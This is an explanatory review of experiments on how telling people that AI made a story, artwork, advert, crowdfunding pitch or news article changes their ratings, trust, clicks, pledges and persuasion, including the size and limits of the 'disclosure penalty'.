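# How Disclosing That Something Is AI-Made Changes Human Trust and Valuation

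## What does it mean to disclose AI, and how do experiments measure the effect?

AI disclosure means telling an audience that AI made or helped to make something, or that the partner in a conversation is an AI. It can be as small as a novelist's note to readers or a chatbot's opening line. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computer science study it because people often judge the same thing differently once they know AI was involved. The disclosure penalty is the drop in ratings, trust, price or engagement after disclosure when the thing itself stays the same. Its size varies between settings. It averaged 6.2% across 16 experiments on creative writing, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business.

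In a small experiment reported in *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 300 Americans one of two summery short stories of about 200 words. Some readers saw the line "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" above the story, others saw "Author: Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", and the rest saw no author line. J. Taylor did not exist, and Claude, made by Anthropic, had written both stories. The researchers excluded people who misremembered the author or the plot, which left 254.

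Readers typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it carried J. Taylor's name and 6 minutes when it carried Claude's. Yet on a seven-point scale that averaged creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the story scored 4.72 under J. Taylor's name and 4.52 under Claude's, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample this size. The author line greatly changed perceived effort, meaning how much work the audience believes the maker put in, but had little detectable effect on liking. Afterwards, 43 of the original 300 readers could not correctly report the author line.

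### What counts as disclosure

Todasco and Cesare's author line imitates a statement by the maker. *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* gives a real example in a September 2026 article from Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites and software. The American television station KXAN stated at the end of a story that its journalists had gathered the facts and that AI had helped convert the story into its published format.

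A platform can also attach a visible label, a notice that people can see or hear, to somebody else's work. Google Docs, for example, has labeled part of a document "This section resembles AI text". That label is a software guess that may be wrong, which is one reason to distinguish it from an admission by someone who knows whether AI was used.

One form of disclosure is for a bot to identify itself as AI. Lawmakers have taken most interest in this form, and a law that requires it is called a bot-disclosure mandate. The European Union's AI Act, which *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) takes as its starting point, requires companies whose systems talk directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This duty perhaps matters most for companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

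Exposure differs from disclosure in that someone else, or a piece of software, reveals AI use that the user kept quiet about. The audience learns both that AI was involved and that the user chose not to mention it, so any drop in trust mixes reactions to the two. People may also suspect AI use without being told of it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews from readers who conclude that an unlabeled book came from AI.

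Disclosures also differ in how much AI use they report. AI-generated work comes mainly from AI, while AI-assisted work comes from a person with some help from AI. A label that says only "made with AI" doesn't specify which is meant. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment on news, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) wrote separate notices for the two cases. One read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", and the other mentioned only an extra layer of editing.

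Unlike visible AI labels, watermarks and provenance metadata are read by software. A watermark is a signal hidden in AI output that software can detect and people usually cannot. Anthropic has put a statistical watermark into text from its newer Claude models. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how people and software made and edited it. An industry coalition called C2PA maintains a voluntary standard for these records, which uses cryptography to let software check a file's origin and history. Readers don't perceive either mark, so neither can affect their opinion until a platform detects it and shows a visible label. The experiments on human judgement measure the effect of that label, and how reliably software detects the marks is a separate technical question.

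### Telling the label from the content

Every experiment on disclosure has to separate the stated source (who the audience is told made something) from the actual source (who made it). The cleanest way is to vary the two independently, so that some people read human writing labeled as AI and others read AI writing labeled as human. Suppose such an experiment produced the following average ratings on a seven-point scale. The numbers are invented.

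| | Stated source: a person | No source stated | Stated source: AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| AI-written text | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

In each column, the AI text is rated 0.4 higher than the human text, which is the effect of the content. In each row, the rating is 0.6 lower under the AI label than under the human label, which is the effect of the label. The two correctly labeled cells, human text under a human label (5.0) and AI text under an AI label (4.8), differ by only 0.2 because readers' preference for the AI's writing offsets most of the drop caused by its label. A researcher who had only those two cells might wrongly conclude that readers care little whether a text is AI-made.

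The middle column matters most to anyone deciding whether to disclose, since the alternative to admitting AI use is usually saying nothing, and only sometimes using a false human name. The penalty in the table is 0.5 compared with saying nothing, and 0.6 compared with a human name. The difference between the two baselines can be much larger. Todasco and Cesare's stories scored lowest with no author line (4.37), so they found no penalty for disclosure compared with saying nothing. That baseline may also shift. If labels become common, unlabelled content may gain credibility simply because other content is labelled, an effect known as implied authenticity.

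In real data, the effects of the label and the text's origin may not simply add up the way they do in the invented example. An AI label might hurt AI text more than human text, for example if it prompts readers to look for stock phrases, which they then find. Only the crossed design can reveal this. Todasco and Cesare used only AI text, so they ran just the bottom row. This costs less and still isolates the label's effect on AI text, but it cannot show how the same label would affect human text.

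Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, came close to the full design. They took 30 pieces from *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had the AI model GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people each compared five pairs and picked the version that better fitted the named style. They picked the AI's version 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels, which credited GPT-4's text to Queneau. The texts were the same in every condition, so the labels alone account for the difference of 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels.

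Because the human label named a celebrated author, some of the swing may reflect respect for Queneau in particular. Haverals and Martin got the same pattern when they repeated the test with plainer wording, but the judges in those repeats were AI models, so respect for Queneau may still explain some of the swing among human readers.

Many studies that sound relevant don't label the content. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people human-written posts and AI-altered versions without marking which was which. Trust in the two kinds did not differ detectably, and when later asked to identify the AI versions, people were right 49% of the time. Because readers weren't told which posts AI had altered, this result doesn't show that they don't mind AI. The study compares conditions in the middle column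 of the table, where only the content varies, and its result is compatible with a penalty of any size in the right-hand column.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers use "trust" to mean several different things. Trust in a person is the willingness to be vulnerable to their actions, a definition Joos and colleagues borrow from management research. Questionnaires usually break it into the person's ability, good will and integrity. Belief in a claim means thinking it is true. *AI disclosure dilemma*, from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, reports that an "AI-generated" label made people trust news stories 7 to 14 percentage points less, which is a finding about belief. Liking covers enjoyment, beauty and perceived quality. Willingness to pay is the price someone would give, which may fall even when enjoyment does not.

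Behaviour here means what people do when a choice has, or seems to have, consequences. Researchers have had strangers send each other real money after reading a message that might carry an AI label, and *How to Disclose?* (2026) measures the performance of crowdfunding campaigns. Ratings and behaviour can give different results. Prajod and colleagues let readers spend tokens to reveal the source behind a news article. A one-line AI notice led more readers to check the source but did not change the trust they reported in a questionnaire. However, readers said in interviews that they checked sources mainly because the topic interested them, and only secondarily because they had doubts.

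Many studies also measure perceptions that might explain how an AI label affects people's evaluations. These include perceived effort, perceived authenticity (the audience's sense that a work or message expresses a real person's thought, feeling or judgement) and legitimacy (the sense that a way of working is normal and proper in its setting).

Because studies use different scales, researchers convert their results into Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For example, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them guess again. They told some people that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants.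 They then scored each person on what fraction of the distance to the advice they moved. Someone who moved from 143 to 152 pounds covered 9 of the 20 pounds and scored 0.45.

That is the average for people who believed the advice came from an algorithm. The average for the others was 0.30. Individual scores had a spread of about 0.36 in both groups, so d is the difference between the averages, 0.15, divided by 0.36, or 0.42. The same calculation for Todasco and Cesare's story gives 0.20 divided by roughly 1.42, or 0.14. To detect an effect that small four times out of five, an experiment needs about 800 people in each group. Theirs had about 80, too few to distinguish a small penalty from none.

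### Preferring people to machines, and the reverse

The weight-guessing result, in which advice was more persuasive when labelled as a machine's, is part of an older debate. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing the predictions of simple formulas with those of human experts. The formulas did better, and the experts resisted the finding. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to a machine's even when the machine's is as good or better. Participants could stake a bonus on the forecasts of a statistical model or a person. The model was more accurate in all five studies, but people who had seen it make mistakes abandoned it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They forgave people's larger errors more readily. Participants who had not yet seen the model err mostly chose it, so, as Logg and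 colleagues pointed out, the paper does not prove a general distrust of machines, though later writers often cited it as if it did. In several experiments, Logg and colleagues found what they called algorithm appreciation: lay people gave more weight to identical advice when it was attributed to an algorithm. People with professional forecasting experience relied on the algorithm less, which made them less accurate. In 2025 the participants in *In Praise of Computation* split about evenly when choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. This research therefore shows no settled aversion to algorithms that could carry over to generative AI. Much of it also concerns questions with a right answer, unlike the evaluation of a short story.

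### Who thinks disclosure is necessary

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, cite a survey of more than 6,000 people in which 93.8% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. They also studied what makes people consider disclosure necessary. Each of 727 Americans read one scenario that cast them as the reader or writer of a text, such as a cover letter, a software tutorial or a science fiction story, and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

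Readers' odds of calling disclosure necessary fell by about 70% when the writer had worked from a clear plan and steered the AI towards it. Their odds were about 2.6 times as high when much of the AI's text went into the final version nearly unchanged, and the effect on writers was not detectably different. Disclosure also seemed more necessary when the writer could not have produced something comparable alone, but the direction of this effect is somewhat uncertain because the paper's appendix prints the two wordings for this factor under swapped headings. Neither the purpose of the text nor the writer's effort made a detectable difference. The result for effort is odd, given how closely effort tracked enjoyment in Todasco and Cesare's experiment.

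The study's headline result, that writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary, describes cases in which the writer had no plan and left the direction to AI. Where the writer had directed the AI, the study's coefficients imply that writers and readers were almost equally likely to think disclosure necessary. The disagreement is therefore concentrated in the cases where readers most want disclosure. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers give themselves too much credit for the finished text, or have stopped noticing AI because it is built into their writing tools.

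Some writers hesitate to disclose AI use because they fear how others will react. One participant said they would like to disclose but feared driving away readers who are critical of AI and would assume it had done more than it had. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a respondent who was not ashamed of the work still felt a need for caution because "there is a stigma". Others disclosed willingly because they did not want to take credit they had not earned.

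An experiment by Prajod and colleagues with 40 news readers gives some support to the fear that disclosing AI lowers trust. About two-thirds said they preferred a detailed notice, which listed what the AI had done, confirmed that a human editor had checked the article and gave an address for reporting errors. That notice was also the only one that lowered trust and subscriptions. The sample was small, and readers stated their preferences in interviews, with all the notices in front of them, while the loss of trust appeared as they read. Both results could still hold, because a reader may want to know about AI in order to trust the article less.

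## Do people value creative work and adverts less when told that AI made them?

On average they do, though usually by a small amount. The largest body of evidence on creative writing comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), whose 16 experiments produced the average fall of 6.2% that Michigan Ross reported. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the researchers paid 27,491 people in the United States to read and rate a short poem or piece of prose. They preregistered every experiment, meaning they filed their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

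Each reader saw one text, with a randomly assigned introductory line crediting it to either an AI model or a person, usually described as "a participant in a prior study". ChatGPT wrote the texts in 15 of the 16 experiments. Because the credited person was usually an anonymous amateur, respect for a famous name can't explain the results, though it might explain those of Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau.

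Telling readers that AI wrote a text lowered their ratings by a statistically detectable amount in 14 of the 16 experiments, according to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary written for publishers. It puts the average effect at a Cohen's d of 0.24. This means a reader who thought a person wrote the text would rate it higher than a reader who thought AI did about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Readers also found the AI-labelled writing less authentic, which statistically accounted for nearly all of the drop in ratings.

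### Attempts to remove the penalty

Raj and colleagues spent most of the project looking for conditions under which the penalty would shrink.

| What the researchers varied | Experiments | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text: first or third person, poem or prose, emotional tone, human or non-human characters | 5 | 13,099 | No consistent change in the penalty |
| The instructions: judge the text as art, or for objective quality and coherence | 1 | 3,590 | No detectable change |
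| Beliefs about the AI: articles on its abilities, facts about it, a name and a personality | 5 | 6,006 | No consistent change |
| The question: whether readers had mixed feelings, as well as how appealing the text was | 2 | 1,703 | Appeal still fell; mixed feelings did not increase |
| Human involvement: a person who used AI as a tool | 3 | 3,093 | No detectable relief |

Some effects that appeared in one experiment disappeared when the researchers tested them again. In one experiment, the penalty for AI authorship was smaller for stories about aliens, which fitted the researchers' idea that people mainly object to machines writing about human life. In a second version with revised stories, the penalty was no longer smaller for stories about aliens, and the penalty on creativity and quality was larger for stories about animals. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait increased the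 penalty the first time but had no detectable effect in later repeats. Running this many comparisons will produce a few chance results, and these two would probably have passed for real findings if the researchers had stopped early.

Crediting a person alongside the AI barely reduced the penalty, which matters most to working writers. In the last experiment, 1,572 people each read one of five prize-winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition. The stories dated from 2018 to 2022, so their authors had presumably written them without AI. Ratings fell by 0.393 points when the introduction credited an AI model and by 0.390 when it credited a person using an AI model. The penalty therefore applies to human prose as well as ChatGPT's.

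However, the collaboration label did not specify how much the AI had done. A reader could easily picture someone typing one sentence into ChatGPT and submitting the result, in which case it would be reasonable to treat the two labels alike. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much less readers would value a novel if its author disclosed using AI only for a title or for checking the plot.

Another limit, which Dolan (2026) notes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, is that the participants came from an online platform whose users tend to be fairly tech-savvy. They were also paid to read a short text. Someone who has chosen a 400-page novel and is enjoying it may react differently to a note about AI on the last page, perhaps by feeling more cheated.

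### What changed after the first draft

*Art-ificial Intelligence*, the researchers' draft of March 2023, had first reported a different result, that disclosure had "no meaningful effect" on short stories. In its experiment, 1,383 people read a piece of 500 to 600 words about the moon landing, the disappearance of the aviator Amelia Earhart, or the *Mona Lisa*. Half the pieces were fiction and half were factual. Ratings of quality, creativity and enjoyment were about the same whether the piece was attributed to ChatGPT or to "an author".

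In a second experiment in the same draft, however, 1,342 people read poems about impermanence, regret or memory, and those who believed that ChatGPT had written them rated them lower (d between 0.14 and 0.18). The drop came mostly from poems in the first person. Raj and colleagues concluded that people accept AI writing in general but dislike it when it imitates personal experience.

Later experiments overturned that conclusion. The poem study became the first of the 16 published experiments. That count excludes a pilot because it included nonfiction, and the pilot is evidently the old story experiment. The researchers report that including it gives a similar average. They later tested new stories, written with the more capable GPT-4, and found a penalty for third-person prose as well. In June 2024 they withdrew the draft, noting that its findings no longer reflected the new data.

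The original null result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true penalty for those stories had been 0.24, an experiment with 1,383 people would have missed it less than 1% of the time. Something about the texts, the label or the date probably mattered. When discussing differences among their early experiments, the researchers suggest that people may react differently to better AI writing, or that the novelty of ChatGPT in early 2023 may have softened opinions, but they did not test either idea directly.

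Todasco and Cesare's short-fiction experiment is only weak evidence for a second exception, because it was too small to rule out a penalty as large as Raj and colleagues' average. Readers with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written, but opinion of AI made no such difference for the stories labelled as human-written. An average penalty can therefore combine readers who don't mind AI authorship with others who mind a lot. Raj and colleagues found no consistent differences by demographic group or familiarity with AI tools, but people can know AI tools well and still dislike them.

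### Pictures

The broadest evidence for visual art is a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025), which pools the results of experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. The experiments compared people's responses to art they believed AI had made with responses to art that was labelled as human-made or had no label. They produced 191 effect sizes, each a measured difference on one question, and many experiments supplied several.

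De Rooij sorted them into three groups. Judgements of visual features, such as colour and shape, showed a small negative effect, based on 16 effect sizes from only six studies. Judgements of emotion and value, such as beauty, liking and awe, also showed a small one, from 94 effect sizes in 27 studies. The effect on meaning was moderate, from 49 effect sizes in 26 studies. That group covers what a viewer takes the work to express, how profound it seems and how much skill it required. (The three groups contain 159 effect sizes, fewer than the 191 that de Rooij extracted.)

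It makes sense that ratings of meaning fall the most. Viewers who learn that AI made a painting learn nothing new about its colours, but quite a lot about whether somebody struggled with the brushwork or was trying to convey grief. If a program made the picture, a lower rating for the artist's skill may be correct. Some of what researchers call bias is an ordinary inference from new information. That defence is less convincing for lower colour ratings, since the colours are the same under either label. Still, viewers who like a picture less after seeing the label may mark it down on every question, so a lower rating for vividness doesn't prove that the picture looks duller to them.

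The bias also varies a lot around the average. De Rooij found that it was stronger among older participants and much weaker among younger ones, and suggests this may be a generational shift. If so, the penalty should fade as today's young people replace today's old ones. But people may instead grow more attached to human art as they age, and comparing age groups at one time can't show which explanation is right. Pictures of recognisable things were penalised less on meaning than abstract work, but more on emotion.

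The bias was also stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Bias against AI art is so deep*, de Rooij said that it nearly disappears in some settings. Most research on labels takes place online, so the published averages may overstate the bias among people who see a picture in person. De Rooij has funding to test this in more realistic settings and expected the first results in late 2026.

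De Rooij also objects that many experiments present AI as an independent artist, when real artists mostly use it as a material. That description may make people think of machines replacing humans, and so provoke a stronger reaction than an accurate one would. This is a fair criticism of the art experiments, but when Raj and colleagues presented AI as something a writer works with, the penalty was just as large.

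### Awe, empathy and donations

*Defending humankind*, by Millet and colleagues, reports four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants preferred the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as AI-made. People who think of creativity as uniquely human reacted more strongly.

Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon studied the social consequences of telling people that AI made an artwork, in five experiments with more than 1,500 people that Petrova (2026) describes in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*. The first took place in two large American art museums, rather than with a typical online sample. Visitors looked at pictures of miners, garment workers and survivors of natural disasters. AI had generated every image, but half the visitors were told that the artist was a human called Jamie Kendricks. Visitors who believed that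 AI had made the pictures reported less empathy with the people in them. A second experiment found the same result when it gave some human paintings a false AI label.

The third experiment used poems about love, nature or family and also measured awe. Readers felt less awe when they thought a computer program had written the poem, and this statistically accounted for their lower empathy. In the fourth, passers-by in an office building lobby looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then give part of their payment to charity. Those who thought AI had made the painting were less likely to donate, so the effect appeared in behaviour and not just in ratings. The last experiment measured the components of awe. Viewers found a painting of tsunami survivors less vast and less of a challenge to how they saw the world when they thought AI had made it.

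White and Ponce de Leon mostly chose images of suffering, which may have widened the gap. A painter may have met or read about the disaster survivors in a painting, whereas an AI picture may show nobody in particular. Feeling less for people who might not exist is not obviously prejudice against machines. Repeating the study with the label "AI image based on a photograph of a real survivor" would be useful. Cheerful or whimsical pictures might also give a different result.

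### Rating one work or choosing between two

Art experiments may disagree partly because they ask the question in different ways. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, had 250 people give ratings in one experiment and 102 people choose between two options in another. The people who chose between options liked and valued human art more, but the ratings did not reliably show this preference. The researchers conclude that rating scales may be too blunt to detect such preferences.

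This is plausible because a generous person's 5 may be a strict person's 3, and this noise can hide a small difference between two groups. When one person judges both works, the noise cancels out. But a forced choice can exaggerate a difference. Someone who slightly prefers the human picture has to give the same answer as someone who can't stand the other one, so a weak preference can produce a large majority.

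Whether a study should have people judge works singly or compare them depends on the real decision it is meant to reflect. Someone choosing a print for the living room compares several, while a reader halfway through a story is not comparing it with anything. Jacobs and colleagues argue that comparison is closer to how people normally encounter art. Raj and colleagues had each person judge a single text, so their 6.2% may understate how much an AI label lowers people's valuation of a book sold beside human-written ones. The large swing in Haverals and Martin's literary experiment came from choices between pairs.

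### When the source is hidden

None of this means that people like AI's work less when they don't know where it came from. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) had three AI models and 28 writers, nearly all of them current students or graduates of leading American creative writing programmes, write passages of 200 to 450 words. Each passage was in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh. The 28 writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

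The researchers first prompted the AI models with the same instructions the writers received, and the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on each author's complete works, and the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of comparisons. The lay readers preferred AI in both rounds. They tended to praise passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, syntax and the characters' inner lives.

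*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used the same kind of contest with 516 general readers, who also favoured the AI writing on quality. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) compared unlabelled human and AI images and discussed what a shift in taste towards synthetic art would mean for society.

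The same person can prefer AI's work and still value it less when it is labelled as AI's. Haverals and Martin found both. Correct labels lowered the preference for GPT-4's versions by 7.5 percentage points, enough to turn a narrow win into a narrow loss. If labels lowered expert judges' preference for the fine-tuned passages by as much, it would drop from 62% to about 54%, and AI would still win. This is only an illustration, because the 7.5-point figure comes from different readers and texts. Whether labelled AI work beats human work depends on its quality as well as the size of the penalty, so better models can overcome the penalty even if it never shrinks.

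Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Some writers questioned their criteria for good writing, and others stressed the difference between how people and machines write. Many lost confidence in their ability to tell good AI writing from human writing. Several came to see the purpose of writing as process and intention rather than the quality of the prose. Interviews can't measure a penalty for disclosure, but these show writers shifting their attention from the quality of a text, where they had just preferred AI, to its origins. A critic could object that they changed their criteria after the fact. The writers could answer that they had never had to consider origins before, because every good story they had read had come from a person.

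### Clicks on adverts

Advertisers measure value more crudely, by whether people click. *Is that your best effort?* (June 2026), by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice, combines eight studies using experiments and data from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. MediaCat UK reports in *AI disclosure* that the click-through rate (the share of people shown an advert who click on it) was 2.23 percentage points lower for adverts labelled as AI-made. People who saw the disclosure assumed that the advert had taken little effort and that the product was poor. The drop was larger for handmade goods and smaller when the advert stressed the efficiency of machines.

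MediaCat UK doesn't give the click rate for the unlabelled adverts, so the relative size of the 2.23-point fall is unknown. The label cut clicks by a bit less than a quarter if 10% of people clicked on the unlabelled adverts, but by about three-quarters if 3% did. A fall that large would be impossible for any advert that fewer than 2.23% of people click on. The figure therefore can't be used to forecast results for an ordinary campaign, although the direction of the effect and its dependence on the product are still informative.

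*Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, an article in The Decoder, describes a study by researchers at New York University and Emory University. Adverts that AI had created from scratch got a click-through rate 19% higher than human-made ones, but an AI label cut the rate by about 31.5% in relative terms. (This would match Patil and Rice's result if their unlabelled adverts had a click rate of about 7%, which would be high for an online advert.) If both figures apply to the same campaign, a human-made advert that drew 100 clicks could be replaced by an AI-made one that would draw 119 without a label and about 82 with one. An advertiser who has to label AI adverts would then get more clicks by using a human designer, before counting what the designer costs. Adverts that people had made and AI had then modified did no better than the originals and sometimes did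 worse, so they would not have the 19% advantage to offset the effect of a label.

The advertising industry has already used the 31.5% drop in clickthroughs to argue for limiting AI labels. MediaPost's *IAB AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third* describes a framework from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, which accepts labels where AI could mislead consumers but argues that elsewhere they penalise advertisers "without protecting consumers". The bureau's members would benefit from fewer labels. The argument also assumes that consumers lose nothing by not knowing, which is doubtful because nearly a third of the clicks disappeared once people knew.

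An industry study of video adverts found no such harm. Using a sample of 900 Americans, it compared unlabelled adverts with adverts carrying one of four labels that American and European lawmakers were considering, including a text notice in the first three seconds and an icon that stayed on screen throughout. TV Technology, in *AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*, quotes the conclusion that for well-made adverts disclosure "is not the threat the industry assumed it was". The sample is rather small to support that conclusion. If the researchers split it evenly, about 180 people saw each version, and any single comparison would miss a penalty as large as the one for creative writing nearly four times in ten. A small icon in a moving video may also be easy to miss, and it couldn't put off viewers who didn't notice it.

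The wording of the label seems to matter more in advertising than it did in fiction. MediaCat UK also describes a small interview study from Linnaeus University in Sweden, in which people aged 18 to 30 trusted adverts "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they called cheap and lazy. In *More Than Saying "It's AI"* (2026), a clearer explanation of AI's role made the way the advert was created seem more credible and improved attitudes to the advert. The explanation worked better when the company presented it as a response to outside demands, or as compliance with a regulation, than when the company seemed to volunteer it. Both studies report opinions that people gave to researchers, and neither shows that better wording wins back clicks.

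*How to Disclose?*, by Wang and Liang, cites 2025 research on short-form video in which disclosure could make viewers more willing to engage, particularly when they thought the AI was capable. This is only what viewers said they would do, but it suggests that AI is part of the attraction of some entertainment.

### Money

There is less evidence about what people will pay for than about what they like. Raj and colleagues gave 864 participants the chance to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author. The AI label had no detectable effect on how many did so. The plain AI label did not detectably lower the appeal of the text in this experiment either, so the result doesn't show that people are more tolerant of AI writing when paying for it than when rating it.

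Wang and Liang's own study, which involves much more money, uses data from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where people pledge money to projects that don't exist yet. In August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to declare their use of AI in a public section of the project page. Wang and Liang collected 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the rule, and classed 14.9% as AI-related by searching titles and descriptions for AI terms. They then compared how outcomes changed for these projects and for all the others, so that a general slump on the site would not be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

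After the rule, funds raised by AI-related projects fell by 39.8% relative to the others, and their number of backers fell by 23.9%, which implies that the average pledge per backer also fell by about a fifth. AI-related projects had raised roughly 25% more than comparable projects before the rule, and they raised roughly 25% less afterwards. These figures come from real pledges, and the fall in funds is several times larger than any effect in the rating experiments.

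The fall probably isn't all due to disclosure, though. Only 5.9% of the projects after the rule declared any use of AI. If AI-related projects were as common after the rule as in the whole sample, about six in ten of them carried no declaration but still count towards the 39.8%. The search terms would also catch gadgets that advertised the AI inside them, which backers knew about before the rule came in. The two groups of projects followed similar trends in the year before August 2023, which makes the comparison more credible, but backers may still have grown tired of AI products in the following year for other reasons, such as a flood of weak ones. The 39.8% is best read as the fall for AI projects once the rule existed. The fall caused by a single honest declaration could be a good deal smaller or, for the projects that made one, larger.

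Among the projects that declared their use of AI, those in which AI had produced most of the output lost more. Projects also lost more when the statement was gushing, and less when it was specific or sounded personal and candid. Wang and Liang checked these patterns in four online experiments, in which people read edited versions of real Kickstarter statements and reported how willing they would be to pledge. Vague or overexcited statements made readers suspect that the creator was exaggerating about the AI, and then doubt the creator's competence. The pledges were hypothetical, and each test compared one disclosure with another.

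Detailed disclosure helped here, whereas Prajod and colleagues found that news readers' trust fell only when the notice was long. The difference may arise because backers rely on a stranger to finish a product, and a precise account of which tasks the AI did is evidence that the stranger has a plan.

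## Do people believe labelled news and messages less, and are they persuaded less?

An AI label on a news article can affect readers in four ways. It can lower credibility, meaning how trustworthy the article or its publisher seems. It can also lower belief in the article's claims, weaken its effect on readers' opinions, or make them less willing to share it. These outcomes don't always change together. Someone can distrust a tabloid, believe its report that a bridge has closed, think no worse of the mayor who closed it, and still forward the story to a friend who drives that way.

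AI labels tend to make news and messages seem slightly less credible. So far they have had no detectable effect on opinions, and the evidence on belief and sharing is more mixed.

### Credibility

In a meta-analysis, Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 effect sizes from 31 studies that compared news labelled as AI-written with news labelled as human-written. Readers rated the AI-labelled articles as slightly less credible and thought slightly less of their source, and both differences were statistically significant. An earlier review of 30 experiments, Wang and Huang's *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, also found a small negative effect on credibility.

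Kim and colleagues then looked at why the penalty varies. Topic made no detectable difference, although the results leaned the way they expected, with a larger penalty for more value-laden subjects. The penalty was larger when a person had in fact written the article than when AI had.

Honest disclosure puts the AI label on AI text, where the penalty is smaller. The larger penalty falls on human journalists whose work is labelled as AI by mistake, for example because detection software misjudged it. However, Kim and colleagues compared different studies, and those that used human articles may have differed in other ways too, such as their date or subject. The penalty may be smaller for AI-written news because it already reads slightly like a machine's work, so a human byline adds less to it. That would be hard to reconcile with *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake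 news*, a study in 27 European countries in which AI-written headlines scored slightly higher for credibility than human-written ones (2.40 against 2.34).

A 2026 review of 47 journalism studies, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, seems to contradict the meta-analyses. Of the 28 studies with a usable result for credibility, most found no effect or one that depended on circumstances, and the reviewers concluded that there was no uniform AI penalty. But counting results this way easily hides a small penalty, because experiments of ordinary size usually miss one. Mostly null results are consistent with either a small penalty or none, and only pooling the studies' numerical results can distinguish the two.

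*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) provides the best single estimate for a general population. It used a random sample of 3,861 adults in Britain, whereas most label experiments rely on people who volunteer for online surveys. Everyone read an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen) on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

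The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six rating the article one step lower. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy, but did not make them more worried about misinformation in general.

The penalty shrank when Wang and colleagues first gave people a short explanation of generative AI, although they had expected it to grow. Their figures imply that perceived accuracy fell by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. They suggest that the neutral explanation made AI seem more normal. Many Britons still knew little about AI in mid-2024, when they ran the survey.

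### Opinions

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion by asking 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after they read an AI-written message in favour of it. The four policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose topics on which few people had firm views, because a label can't weaken the effect of a message that persuades nobody.

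Some readers were told that "an expert AI model" had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were shown no author. On average, the messages moved opinion by 9.74 points. The shift was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, and 1.04 points smaller than with the human expert label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

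The experiment can't rule out a modest loss in persuasion. Compared with naming no author, the AI label's plausible effect ranges from a loss of 1.73 points to a gain of 1.96, so the label might have removed up to about 18% of the persuasive effect. Compared with a human expert label, the loss could be as large as 30%. When the researchers dropped readers who hadn't believed the label they saw, the gap between the AI and human expert labels widened to 1.82 points, which was close to statistical significance. Older readers moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human expert label.

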